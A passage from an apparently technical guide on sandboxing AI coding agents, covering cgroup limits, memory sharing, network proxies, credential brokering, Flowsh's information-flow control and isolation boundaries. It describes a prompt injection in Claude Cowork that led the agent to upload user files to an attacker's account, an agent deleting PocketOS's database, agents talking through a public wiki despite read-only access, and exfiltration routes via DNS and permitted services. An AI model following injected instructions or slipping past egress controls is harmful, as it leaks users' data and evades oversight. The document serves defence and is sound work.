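| Exactly the specification | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher |

Up to three times the specification, the extra headroom mostly prevented crashes from brief peaks in memory use. The score hardly changed because most of the agents that crashed were not on track to solve the task anyway. Above three times, agents began to succeed with approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing many data science packages, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

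The effect of generous limits depends on the task. Anthropic ran 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, ten times each, and five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The billing repair is more like those tasks, so generous limits would probably make little difference to it.

Anthropic recommends specifying a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the system kills the container, instead of using one number for both. Terminal-Bench followed the same method for version 4.0, running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that didn't affect the results. It also gave every task eight hours, and the leading models now rarely run out of time.

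### Settings for the billing repair

The developer can measure what the tests need by running them once on the unchanged project and reading `memory.peak`, which records the cgroup's highest memory use. Suppose the answer is 650 MB. Three times that is about 2 GB, which gives these settings for each test command:

```
memory.high       1536M
memory.max        2G
memory.swap.max   0
memory.oom.group  1
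cpu.max           200000 100000
pids.max          256
io.max            8:0 wbps=52428800
```

The third line stops the kernel from moving the test's memory to disk, because doing so can slow the whole laptop. In the last line, `8:0` identifies the disk and the number after it is 50 megabytes a second. Outside the cgroup, the broker allows 1,024 open files per process, 1 GB of disk space, 64 kilobytes of output and 60 seconds.

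The figure of three times the measured peak comes from a different set of tasks, so it is only a starting point. If the repair makes the agent run a larger group of tests, the developer should measure again.

### How much memory agents use

A developer running one agent on a laptop can set generous limits, but a company running hundreds of agents pays for every gigabyte it sets aside, so it needs to know how much they use. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured Claude Code's resource use in containers without limits. It attempted 111 software tasks with the model GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, for a total of 144 runs.

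Running tools took 13 to 24 percent of the total time, depending on the model. Waiting for the model took 40 to 45 percent, and starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48 percent. The paper's figure of 55 to 60 percent for operating system work includes both tools and start-up. Much of the start-up time came from the way the researchers' container software prepared very large images, so other systems may spend far less time on it. Excluding start-up, tools took an average of 20 percent of the time with Haiku and 35 percent with GLM.

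Agents used little processor time, averaging 13 percent of one processor with Haiku and 8 percent with GLM. Memory was a bigger constraint. Claude Code itself held about 185 MB throughout, and its commands added bursts that usually lasted a second or two. Among shell commands, running tests caused the largest bursts. In the most extreme run, a single task on a medical imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB, a ratio of 15.4 to 1. Some tasks never used more than 197 MB.

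A limit based on one successful repair may be wrong for the next. Zheng and colleagues repeated one task three times, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, with a different solution each time. Three runs of one task are too few to establish how much agents vary in general. Agents also tend to run the same test repeatedly, which in the worst case left 502 MB of memory in use.

### How many sandboxes fit on one machine

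Suppose a company runs billing repairs on a server with 64 GB of memory and sets aside 4 GB for the operating system and the broker. If each sandbox reserves enough memory for its peak use, the remaining 60 GB holds 30 sandboxes that peak at 2 GB, or 15 that peak at 4 GB. No sandbox can then take memory from another, but most of the memory is unused most of the time.

Cgroup limits can add up to more than the machine has, so the company could also start more sandboxes and let them share. Zheng and colleagues' measurements suggest a simple model. Each sandbox, including its agent, holds 200 MB all the time and rises to 2 GB for 2 percent of the time. If *N* sandboxes run independently and there is room for *k* bursts at once, the probability of running out at a given moment is

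P(more than *k* bursts) = Σ C(*N*, *i*) × 0.02^*i* × 0.98^(*N*−*i*), summed from *i* = *k* + 1 to *N*

Here C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* sandboxes from *N*. If each burst lasts two seconds, the results are:

| Sandboxes | Memory held all the time | Bursts that fit at once | How often memory runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, each reserving its peak | 6 GB | 30 | Never |
| 150, sharing | 30 GB | 16 | About once in five or six years |
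| 175, sharing | 35 GB | 13 | About every two days |
| 200, sharing | 40 GB | 11 | Once or twice an hour |

Sharing lets the server run five times as many sandboxes at almost no risk, but adding a third more makes it fail hourly. The model also underestimates the risk, because real sandboxes are not independent. If the company starts 150 repairs at nine o'clock, many will reach their tests at about the same time, but only 16 can burst at once.

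Sharing has worked on a large scale at DeepSeek. Huang and colleagues report running about 380,000 sandboxes at once on machines with a total of roughly 250 TB of memory, or about 660 MB each. At that density, a 64 GB server would hold nearly a hundred sandboxes. DeepSeek's software checks a machine's remaining capacity before creating another sandbox there, and uses several methods to recover memory from idle sandboxes.

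When a shared machine runs out of memory, the kernel may have to kill a process even though no sandbox has exceeded its own limit, and that process could be the broker. The company can protect the broker by putting all the sandboxes inside a parent cgroup with a limit of 60 GB. If that group runs out of memory, the kernel kills only processes inside it. An agent killed this way may lose its conversation as well as its current command, and would then have to start the repair again.

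### Slowing, delaying and undoing commands

Zheng and colleagues built a controller, also called AgentCgroup, to make sharing safer. It puts each shell command in its own cgroup beneath the agent's. The agent can say in advance whether a command will need a lot of memory or a little, and the controller sets `memory.high` accordingly. When memory runs short, small programs inside the kernel slow the less important commands and then freeze them, which preserves their work. If a command dies anyway, the controller adds a plain explanation to its output so that the agent can try something smaller.

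Zheng and colleagues tested the controller by replaying three recorded patterns of memory use at 50 times their original speed. The three replays needed about 1,233 MB at their peaks but had only 1,100 MB to share. Without the controller, the kernel killed one of the replays. With it, all three finished, and the most important one took 2.8 percent longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, the controller reduced the 95th-percentile delay for the most important replay's memory requests from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

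These results are encouraging for a prototype, but the tests used only three recordings and no live agent. The researchers left open whether agents would declare their needs accurately or respond sensibly to the explanations. Two later papers compared versions of AgentCgroup with their own systems, and AgentCgroup did poorly in both.

In *TenonAgent*, Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) point out that slowing a process doesn't free the memory it already holds. Their system removes idle sandboxes from memory when it can rebuild them safely, and delays commands that it expects to need too much memory. On a virtual machine with four processors and 8 GB of memory, it finished a batch of scientific tasks in 7.9 minutes. Without any control, the batch took 43.4 minutes because so many agents ran out of memory or time and had to start again. With AgentCgroup, it took 293.4 minutes.

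*TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, November 2026) raises a different problem with slowing commands. Suppose the invoice test must finish within two seconds. On a crowded machine it may take three and fail, and the agent will then try to speed up code that was never slow. The paper uses the term "tool-call fidelity" for how closely a command's result and running time match what they would have been with guaranteed resources.

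TideSand therefore delays a command before it starts instead of slowing it once it is running. All the agent's model requests pass through a proxy. When the model replies with a shell command, TideSand uses the agent's last three demanding commands to estimate how much processor time the new one will need. The proxy holds back the reply until the machine has enough spare capacity, and the agent can't distinguish this delay from a slow model. While an agent waits for its model, TideSand can also move the sandbox's memory to disk and bring it back before the next command starts.

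If the machine becomes overloaded anyway, TideSand can stop certain commands, restore their sandboxes to a saved state and run the commands again later. This happened to fewer than 0.5 percent of commands. Rerunning a command is safe only if its effects stay inside the sandbox, because a command that had already sent a payment request would send it again.

In replays of recorded agents on a machine with 64 processors and 128 GB of memory, TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many commands per hour as strict reservation. A command counted as faithful if it took less than 10 percent longer than in the slowest of five runs with guaranteed resources. With AgentCgroup, 52 to 84 percent of commands were faithful, 9 to 42 percent below TideSand's result.

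Contention can also distort the result of a task. AlgoTune scores agents on how much they speed up an algorithm. When Li and colleagues scored the same finished solutions under different conditions, simple sharing changed the scores by an average of 77 percent, with enormous variation between tasks, while TideSand changed them by 4 percent.

Both comparisons come from people promoting a rival system. Li and colleagues also had to adapt AgentCgroup, and their version couldn't give each command its own cgroup, which was central to the original design. The exact figures may therefore be unfair to AgentCgroup. The objections still hold, because slowing a command doesn't free its memory or preserve its timing. A company running many billing repairs should queue commands when the server is busy, and slow or kill them only as a last resort.

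### Limits on model calls and money

An agent can waste a lot of money while its sandbox does nothing, because the model runs on someone else's computers. Li and colleagues, the TideSand researchers, calculated that the sandboxes' processors and memory made up 16 percent of the cost of running Terminal-Bench 4.0 with GPT-6 Sol, and 74 percent with the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Cgroups therefore have no control over about five-sixths of the spending with GPT-6 Sol.

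The simplest control is a limit on the number of times the agent may repeat its loop. Docker recommends always setting `max_iterations` for an agent with a shell, and gives 20 to 50 as typical for development. This stops an agent that keeps running the same failing test, but it limits spending only roughly, because providers charge by the token (a short piece of text) and calls vary greatly in length. On version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

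Suppose the billing agent makes 40 calls to GPT-6 Sol, which in October 2026 cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If each call sends 50,000 tokens and returns 1,000, the input costs $4 and the output costs 40 cents. Most of the money goes to resending the conversation with each call. If the agent reads a huge log file, every later call costs more, even though the number of calls stays the same.

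Enforcing a firm budget requires a component that every model request must pass through, such as a proxy that holds the key to the model service. Before forwarding a request, the proxy adds the cost of the input to the cost of the longest reply it allows, and refuses the request if the total exceeds the remaining budget. When several agents share a budget, the proxy has to reserve that amount before each call and return the unused part afterwards. Otherwise, it could approve two agents' calls against the same remaining money. A counter inside the harness is easier to build, but a sub-agent or a second program with the same key can bypass it.

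Other paid services need their own limits. If an agent is allowed to rent cloud servers, killing its sandbox does not stop them, and they keep costing money. The cloud account needs a cap on how many servers the agent can start and a rule that shuts them down after a set time.

### Small commands that do great damage

Resource limits protect against waste and denial of service, in which a program uses so much of a machine that other programs can't run, whether the cause is a bug, an injected instruction or a hostile package. But the harm a command does has little to do with the resources it uses. Deleting the billing project takes a fraction of a second and hardly any memory. The agent that destroyed PocketOS's database needed only one short web request, while a harmless test run might use two processors for a minute.

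The tests need far more resources than the deletion, so limits low enough to block the deletion would also block the tests. A limit can interrupt damage that takes time, such as overwriting a large archive, but by then the agent may have ruined part of the archive. File permissions, a copy of the project and approval at the database protect against deletion directly.

A command can crash the whole machine without exceeding any limit. On DeepSeek's platform, an agent ran `grep`, a text search command, across the whole directory tree. When the search read a special file through which the kernel reports on memory, it triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Hiding that file would have prevented this crash, but when sandboxes share a kernel, another such bug triggered in one can crash them all.

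## Network isolation and the handling of credentials

An agent without a network connection could not have sent the request that deleted PocketOS's database. The billing job needs a connection only to fetch a package, so the broker can start every command without network access and give only the installer a single outbound route.

On Linux, a command run in a new network namespace has no way to send data to another machine. The namespace starts with only a loopback interface, through which programs on the same machine communicate, and the laptop's wifi stays in the original namespace. If the test's database uses an ordinary network port, the developer can now allow internet sockets in the system call filter, because those sockets reach only other processes in the sandbox.

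### One route to a proxy

The installer's route leads to a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others. The broker runs it outside the sandbox and mounts its socket inside. A download then takes these steps:

1. The installer reads the proxy's address from an environment variable and connects to a port on the loopback interface.
2. A small relay in the sandbox passes the traffic to the proxy's socket.
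3. The installer asks the proxy for a connection to `packages.example`, port 443.
4. The proxy compares the name and port with the installer's rules.
5. If a rule matches, the proxy looks up the server's address, checks it and opens the connection itself.
6. The proxy records the result.

The log might contain one permitted connection and one refusal:

```
14:31:02 installer packages.example:443 address=10.20.0.12 rule=install
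         result=allow sent=3KB received=1.8MB
14:31:04 installer stats.example:443 rule=none result=refuse
```

Claude Code works in much the same way on Linux. According to Anthropic, common tools such as `curl` read the proxy variables, while most database drivers ignore them and can't connect even to an allowed host. The namespace enforces the restriction by leaving programs no route except through the proxy, whose address the variables supply.

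When a database driver fails inside the sandbox, a developer can use a Claude Code setting to run the affected command outside it, but the command then has the developer's full access. A relay that forwards one port to one database takes more work but keeps the sandbox's other limits in place.

A proxy also needs to be switched on. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has one setting that gives commands network access and another that starts the filtering proxy. If only network access is turned on, commands can connect anywhere.

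### Addresses, host names and requests

A rule can match a network address, a host name or an individual web request:

| The rule matches | Example for the installer | What it can't distinguish | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and port | `10.20.0.12`, port 443 | Different sites at the same address | A firewall or proxy |
| Host name | `packages.example` | Uploads from downloads, or one user's account from another's | A proxy that receives the name |
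| Request | `GET` under `packages.example/python/` | Ordinary requests from ones with a secret in the web address | A proxy that can decrypt the traffic |

Rules based on IP addresses are weak on the public internet because hosting companies serve many sites from the same addresses. Wang and Zheng point out that an agent allowed to reach a model provider's address may also be able to reach an attacker's service at that address.

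Host name rules are more precise, but most web traffic is encrypted with TLS, which limits what the proxy can check. The proxy can detect which host the installer asked for, when it connected and how much data passed each way, but it can't read the page requested, the passwords or the data. It also can't confirm that the encrypted request is for the host the installer named. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this gap to reach a host that isn't on the list.

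To check individual requests, the proxy has to decrypt them. It presents its own certificate in place of the package server's, applies the rules to the decrypted request, and sends the request on over a second encrypted connection. The installer will refuse the proxy's certificate unless the developer configures the installer to trust the authority that signed it. The developer should add that authority only inside the sandbox, since anyone who stole the authority's key could impersonate any website to a machine that trusts it. The proxy can also read every password that passes through it, so its memory and logs need protection.

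Restricting an agent to certain types of web request can block many uploads. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option that limits Codex's cloud agents to `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS`, the methods meant for retrieving information. But a `GET` request can include a secret in its URL, and the server can store that secret. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but communicated with other agents by writing to a public wiki. A safe policy therefore treats every request as sending data.

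### Name lookups, local services and cloud metadata

Looking up a host name also sends data. The query travels through the domain name system (DNS) to a server chosen by the name's owner, so a program can leak a secret by including it in the name it looks up. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through trusted resolvers, the servers that handle these queries, but a trusted resolver may still forward the query to the attacker's server. It is safer to give the sandbox no DNS access and let the proxy look up a name only after a rule has approved it.

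The proxy must then check the address it gets back. An attacker who controls a name can point it at a harmless public address during the check and at a machine on the company's network a moment later. This attack, called DNS rebinding, is another check-to-use race. Codex blocks names that resolve to non-public addresses, but OpenAI says this only reduces the risk, because eliminating it would also require the connection to use the exact address that Codex checked. Sandlock prevents rebinding by keeping the addresses it looked up at the start, but this rules out wildcard names.

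Local addresses need particular care because the proxy runs outside the sandbox. If the proxy accepted a request for `localhost`, it would connect to the laptop's services, some of which, such as debuggers, may accept commands without a password. On a rented cloud server, the address `169.254.169.254` usually leads to a metadata service, which can give programs on that server temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. An agent that reached the metadata service could obtain those credentials without needing a password.

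Claude Code's proxy refuses host names that resolve only to the machine itself or to the metadata address, but allows an approved name on a private network. Codex also blocks private networks, so if the billing company's package server has a private address, a developer using Codex has to add that exact address as an exception. The extra step is worthwhile because internal services often accept requests from anyone who can connect to them.

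### How data leaves through permitted services

An attacker doesn't need their own server if the sandbox can reach a service where anyone can open an account. Anthropic learned this when an outsider reported a flaw in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork needs Anthropic's API to function, so its proxy allowed connections to it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list.

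Anthropic now describes an entry on such a list as a "capability grant", which permits everything the service can do. It fixed the problem with a proxy that decrypts traffic to the interface and accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so requests with an attacker's key fail. The proxy runs inside Cowork's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

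Most lists of approved domains for programmers have the same weakness. OpenAI's preset for common dependencies contains about 70 domains, including services that publish what people upload, such as the code hosts GitHub and GitLab and several public package registries. According to Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, credentials can leak through an approved host in a package on npm, the JavaScript registry, or in a gist, a short text published on GitHub.

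Logs may not reveal such a leak. GitHub says its Copilot coding agent adds a warning to its proposed change when its firewall blocks a request, but an upload to a permitted service triggers no warning. For the billing job, the company can provide a download-only copy of the registry, and the installer's rule can allow access only to that server.

### Fetching first, then working offline

Even a download-only server receives the addresses that the installer requests, so the installer should have nothing worth sending. Wang and Zheng use the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A single billing command would have all three if it installed the package and ran the tests. Separate stages keep them apart:

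| Stage | Network | Private data it can read | Strangers' code it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install | Package server only | None | The package's installation script |
| Edit and test | None | Source code | The installed package |
| Publish | Code host | The reviewed patch | None |

A malicious installation script can contact only the package server, and it can't read the source code. When `pytest` later runs the package alongside the source code, the package has no network connection. The developer reads the patch before publishing it.

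Codex's cloud service is similarly divided into a setup stage with full internet access and an agent stage that is offline by default. OpenAI removes the developer's configured secrets after setup, before the agent starts. This protects them from the agent but not from a malicious package, because an installation script that runs during setup can access both the secrets and the internet.

Staging is awkward when the agent discovers halfway through the repair that it needs another package. The broker can run the installer again, but by then the agent has read private source code, and the package name it requests could contain private data. Someone should approve the exact name and version before the broker sends the request.

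### Credentials that stay outside the sandbox

If the company's package server requires an access token, putting the token in the installer's environment would let the package's installation script read it. agentgateway (2026) describes an alternative, credential brokering, in which the agent sends its request without a credential and a component further along the route adds one.

Claude Code can keep a real token away from the commands it runs by giving them a placeholder that lasts for one session. An installer, for example, sends the placeholder as if it were the token. The proxy checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request. An attacker who steals the placeholder can't log in with it from another machine.

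The proxy has to decrypt the request to make the replacement. If the developer forgets to enable decryption, the server receives the placeholder and refuses the login, so the mistake exposes nothing. Other mistakes can expose credentials. Unless the developer lists the hosts that should receive a token, the proxy will supply it to every permitted host. If Claude Code searches a file for a secret to hide and finds no match, it lets commands read the original file by default. It protects only the credentials that the developer has listed.

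Some credentials are harder for the proxy to replace. Requests to AWS carry a signature calculated from a secret key and the request's contents, so the proxy has to recalculate the signature with the real key. It can't do this for some streaming uploads, which it rejects by default.

Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a version without placeholders, in which code outside the sandbox adds the credential to requests for a chosen host. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes running agents in one container and keeping the model service key and the GitHub token in two others. A draft internet standard by Kenneth Hartman, which agentgateway summarises, also separates the component that approves a request from the one that delivers the credential, so a flaw in the approval code is less likely to expose the secrets.

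None of this prevents an agent in the sandbox from misusing a credential. If a proxy had attached the same token to the deletion request at PocketOS, the database would still have been deleted. The proxy needs to check what the request does as well as where it goes. In the web version of Claude Code, for instance, Anthropic says a proxy attaches the GitHub token only after confirming that the agent is sending changes only to the branch the user configured.

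Credentials should also permit as little as possible. NVIDIA recommends starting a sandbox with few or no credentials and having a broker issue short-lived tokens when a task needs them. Cowork keeps the user's main credentials in the computer's own password store and gives the virtual machine a restricted token for each session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's other access. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes a key that agent-generated code can read but can use only to connect an environment to the service.

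A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but it does little to stop an agent from misusing its own token. At PocketOS, the agent needed only nine seconds to delete a database, so a token that couldn't delete databases would have helped more than one that expired after five minutes. The billing installer's token should only be able to download the approved package.

### Flowsh: rules that depend on what a command has read

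Flowsh, a shell for agents that Kim and colleagues built mostly at Microsoft and presented in November 2026, treats a command differently depending on what it has read. A fixed rule applies in the same way whether the command has read a customer's invoice or nothing at all. Flowsh uses information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and passes them on to anything the data may have influenced. The developer doesn't have to list dangerous sequences of actions, which the history rules in Strands Box require.

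Each label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. Data from a source that an outsider can write to is untrusted. When a command combines several inputs, the result is trusted only if every input was, and its permitted readers are the people who may read all of them. If one file is open to Ana, Ben and Cleo, and another to Ben, Cleo and Dev, only Ben and Cleo may read the result. With ⊔ standing for this combination, a command's label is

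command = conversation ⊔ stored values passed in ⊔ files opened ⊔ servers contacted

In the configuration that Kim and colleagues tested, a command may contact any server if its label is either trusted or public. Suppose the billing developer labels the source code trusted but private, and the new package untrusted but public. A command that tries to look up an exchange rate online would get these answers:

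| What has influenced the command | Its label | May it connect? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer's request | Trusted, public | Yes |
| The source code | Trusted, private | Yes, because no outsider could have prompted the request |
| The new package | Untrusted, public | Yes, because there is nothing private to leak |
| Both the source code and the package | Untrusted, private | No |

The developer can also list a server as a permitted reader of particular data. A command with that data may then contact the server even if its label is untrusted.

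#### How the tracking works

Flowsh runs each command in a Bubblewrap sandbox with an empty network namespace and a route to an outside proxy. It tracks file access with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. Whenever any process in the command opens a file, an eBPF program records the file's inode number, which identifies the file regardless of the name or link used to open it. Flowsh treats opening a file as reading all of it.

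The records go into a 64 MiB buffer. When the buffer is three-quarters full, Flowsh pauses the command and empties most of it. If Flowsh still misses a record, it applies the most restrictive label, because the command may have read any file. Before each network request, Flowsh pauses the command and processes the remaining records, so a program can't open a private file and send its contents before the label changes.

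Files that the command creates or changes receive its final label. Flowsh stores the label with the file. The label survives a restart, and the agent's commands can't alter it. If the agent copies a private invoice into a new file today, a command that opens the copy next week will be under the same restrictions. The command's output also carries the label back into the agent's conversation.

#### How users authorise exceptions

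Flowsh handles files and network requests differently because it can undo only changes to files. It collects those changes in a temporary OverlayFS layer and checks them when the command ends. An untrusted command can edit ordinary project files without approval, but it needs approval to edit files such as version control hooks. If any change breaks a rule, the user accepts or rejects all of the command's changes together, since applying only some of them could leave the project inconsistent.

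The proxy blocks a forbidden network request immediately, and the command continues. When the command ends, Flowsh gives the agent an approval number for that combination of label and destination. The agent can include the number with its next command, and Flowsh then asks the user before running it. Approval covers only that command, label and destination, so letting one command send an invoice to the accountant's server doesn't give later commands access to it.

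#### Security and task completion

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and programming tasks and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, running each task three times. They also planted 19 prompt injections in the emails, web pages and other sources used in the 17 tasks. They assumed that once the model had received an injection, the attacker controlled all of the model's output.

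The evaluation compared Flowsh with four alternatives. One imposed no sandbox limits. Another used a fixed allowlist that followed Claude Code's settings, permitting commonly used domains and protecting certain files. A third, a read-only sandbox, blocked all file changes and allowed network access only to package registries. The last used labels but did not track what happened inside the shell, so it treated all shell output as untrusted and private.

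For one set of runs, the researchers added a perfect approver, who refused every action the attacker had influenced and accepted all others:

| Protection | Office and programming tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 96% | 6.7 | 78% | 9.7 |
| Fixed allowlist | 76% | 5.7 | 64% | 10.0 |
| Read-only sandbox | 47% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
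| Labels without shell tracking | 61% | 1.8 | 68% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88% | 1.2 | 68% | 0.4 |

Flowsh needed far fewer approvals than the alternatives that completed a similar number of tasks, but the size of the reduction depends on the comparison. The allowlist and the setup with no limits both asked before every shell command, even one that only read a file, while Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers labelled the task files trusted and public, which probably explains much of why Flowsh needed so few approvals there.

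In 39 of 45 attacks, Flowsh's first request for approval concerned the attack itself. That should help a reviewer stay alert, but real reviewers make mistakes. Kim and colleagues say they have not tested whether Flowsh's information about labels and destinations helps people decide correctly.

In the other set of runs, nobody was available to approve anything:

| Protection | Office and programming tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
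|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 94% | 51 of 51 | 78% |
| Fixed allowlist | 76% | 3 of 39 | 65% |
| Read-only sandbox | 47% | 0 of 39 | 2% |
| Labels without shell tracking | 35% | 0 of 32 | 21% |
| Flowsh | 59% | 0 of 40 | 62% |

Without an approver, Flowsh completed only 6 of the 27 runs on tasks that combined untrusted and private data, compared with all 24 of the others. Some of the 27 required the agent to send something that Flowsh could not verify was safe, so a person had to decide whether to allow it.

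The tracking slows shell commands, which took 412 to 982 milliseconds with Flowsh and 61 to 78 without limits. Whole tasks took 17 to 34 percent longer and used 17 to 55 percent more tokens. Flowsh also ends every process when a command finishes, so 21 Terminal-Bench runs failed because they needed a server or virtual machine to keep running.

#### Flowsh or a fixed allowlist

With nobody to ask for approval, the agent completed more tasks under the fixed allowlist than under Flowsh. The allowlist failed to stop three attacks, all repeats of a single case in which the agent wrote an editor's settings file, and it let no private data out. But every attempted data theft in the test sent the data to the attacker's own server, which an allowlist blocks easily. The test left out the allowlist's main weakness, uploads to an account on a permitted service, which the Cowork attack used. Flowsh's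 tested policy would have refused such an upload of private data once the agent had read untrusted text.

Flowsh's protection depends on correct labels. Kim and colleagues labelled package registries as trusted, which suits their focus on prompt injection. But a malicious package in the billing job could then read the source code and send it anywhere, because the command would still count as trusted. The rule that lets trusted commands send private data also means the agent could leak that data by mistake or in pursuit of an unwanted goal. Kim and colleagues note that removing the rule would close this gap but require more approvals. Flowsh also labels whole hosts, so if the developer lists GitHub as a permitted reader, it can't distinguish the company's GitHub account from an attacker's.

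For the billing repair, fixed rules are simpler and stricter than Flowsh. The installer needs one server and the tests need no network access, whatever they have read. Flowsh would be more useful if the developer also asked the agent to search the web for other companies' rounding rules and compare them with the private billing code. A list of allowed sites long enough for that search would be too long to be safe.

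## Choosing the isolation boundary: process, container or virtual machine

The filters, file rules and network limits around the billing job all depend on the laptop's kernel. If the new package exploits a flaw in that kernel, it can bypass them all and read the developer's login key. A stronger isolation boundary leaves the package less of the host (the machine running the sandbox) to attack, but it usually takes more work to set up.

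### What has to fail

A restricted process, such as `pytest` under seccomp and Landlock, makes its system calls to the host's kernel. The package can reach the login key by exploiting one flaw in the kernel code that handles its permitted calls, such as Copy Fail, or one mistake in the rules.

A container is also a group of processes on the host's kernel. Container software such as Docker gives the group its own directory tree, copied from a template called an image, and sets up its namespaces, cgroups and seccomp filter. Pillar Security, which analysed 14 sandbox products for coding agents, describes containers as fast but warns that a kernel exploit breaks the boundary. The container software can also have flaws, like the leaked file descriptors in runc. Running it without root rights limits the damage from such flaws, but on a laptop an escaped program would still have the permissions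 of the developer's account.

gVisor, an open-source program from Google, puts a second kernel between the confined program and the host's kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program, or in "user space". Docker explains that its central component, the Sentry, intercepts every system call and handles it with its own code for files, networking and memory. When `pytest` opens the invoice test, the Sentry processes the request and asks the host's kernel only for what it can't do itself, such as reading the disk. A hostile package would normally need a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the small part of the host's kernel that the Sentry uses. The Sentry's own code therefore has to be very reliable, and Abdollahi and colleagues cite earlier work that found vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code.

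A virtual machine has its own kernel, the guest kernel, and the processor confines the machine to the memory the host assigned to it. Firecracker, which AWS developed to run its customers' code, creates microVMs with only a few simulated devices, such as a disk and a network card. Even if the package took over the guest kernel, it would have only the copy of the billing project. To reach the laptop's files, it would then have to exploit a flaw in Firecracker's simulated devices, in the processor or in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines.

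Some processors can also protect a virtual machine's memory from the host's kernel. Cloud companies offer these confidential virtual machines to customers who don't want to trust the provider with their data. The added protection is for the virtual machine rather than the host, so running the billing agent in one would protect the laptop little more than an ordinary virtual machine would. Running the broker in one would help more, because an agent that had taken over the host still couldn't change the broker's rules unless it also found a flaw in the processor, its firmware or the broker.

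Even a strong boundary doesn't protect what the developer shares across it. If a microVM mounts the developer's home directory, the package can read the login key without any exploit. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) notes that an agent with too many permissions inside a container or microVM "still holds every key it was handed".

### Comparing the boundaries

Startup times come from Wang and Zheng, who compare their process sandbox, Sandlock, with other mechanisms, and from Pillar Security, which gives figures for two commercial services, Daytona and E2B.

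| Boundary | Trusted code | Startup time | Source and test conditions | Compatibility | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Host kernel, launcher and any supervisor | 6 ms for Sandlock, 30 ms for Bubblewrap or Firejail | Wang and Zheng; Sandlock on a six-core workstation with Linux 6.18, the other figure approximate | Runs the programs already installed | No administrator rights; Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later |
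| Container | Host kernel and container software | 300 ms for Docker without root, 90 ms for Daytona | Wang and Zheng, approximate, with Docker on their own workstation; Pillar Security, no conditions given | Runs most Linux programs | Images to maintain; running without root needs extra account settings |
| gVisor | The Sentry and part of the host kernel | 200 ms | Wang and Zheng, approximate, no conditions in their table | Some build tools run slowly or fail | A Linux host, with gVisor installed |
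| Firecracker microVM | Firecracker, KVM and the processor | 100 ms, or 150 ms at E2B | Wang and Zheng, approximate, no conditions in their table; Pillar Security, no conditions given | Runs most Linux programs on a kernel of their own | A Linux host with hardware virtualisation, a guest kernel and a disk image |
| Hardware-isolated virtual machine | Processor, firmware and the supervisor's virtual machine | No figure | Abdollahi and colleagues timed tasks, not startup | Runs unmodified agents, but only on certain processors | Modified firmware and kernels, and a way to verify them |

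The two sources disagree about whether containers or microVMs start faster. Wang and Zheng give 300 milliseconds for a container and 100 for a microVM, while Pillar Security gives 90 and 150. The products differ and most of the conditions are unknown, so these figures don't show which is faster. Restricted processes appear to start considerably faster than either.

Startup time matters most when every command gets a new environment. If the billing agent runs a hundred commands, starting a new environment for each would take 0.6 seconds with Sandlock, 10 seconds with Firecracker and 30 seconds with Docker, by Wang and Zheng's figures. But the broker can start one microVM for the whole repair and run each command inside it as a restricted process. The developer then waits for startup only once, for a tenth of a second, which is less time than the model takes to write one reply.

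Compatibility is a more serious reason to avoid a boundary. Wang and Zheng say gVisor can cause problems for build tools that depend on the exact behaviour of system calls. A microVM avoids most of these problems because it runs a real Linux kernel, but it needs hardware virtualisation, which many rented cloud servers don't offer because they are virtual machines themselves.

### What coding agents use by default

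Cornelißen (2026), in *Agenten-Sandbox*, reports that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor now all have a built-in sandbox. In the first half of 2026, the documentation for three of them described these mechanisms:

| Agent | Linux | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Bubblewrap and seccomp | Seatbelt | Its own Windows sandbox, or the Linux one in WSL2 |
| Claude Code | Bubblewrap | Seatbelt | The Linux sandbox in WSL2 |
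| Cursor | Landlock and seccomp | Seatbelt | The Linux sandbox in WSL2 |

Seatbelt is part of the macOS kernel and applies a list of rules to a process and everything it starts. On Linux and macOS, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code therefore all use restricted processes that share the developer's kernel. This suits a product that has to work as soon as someone installs it, since the agent can use the compilers and libraries already on the machine and needs no image. Codex and Cursor confine shell commands by default, but users had to turn on Claude Code's sandbox when Anthropic introduced it in October 2025.

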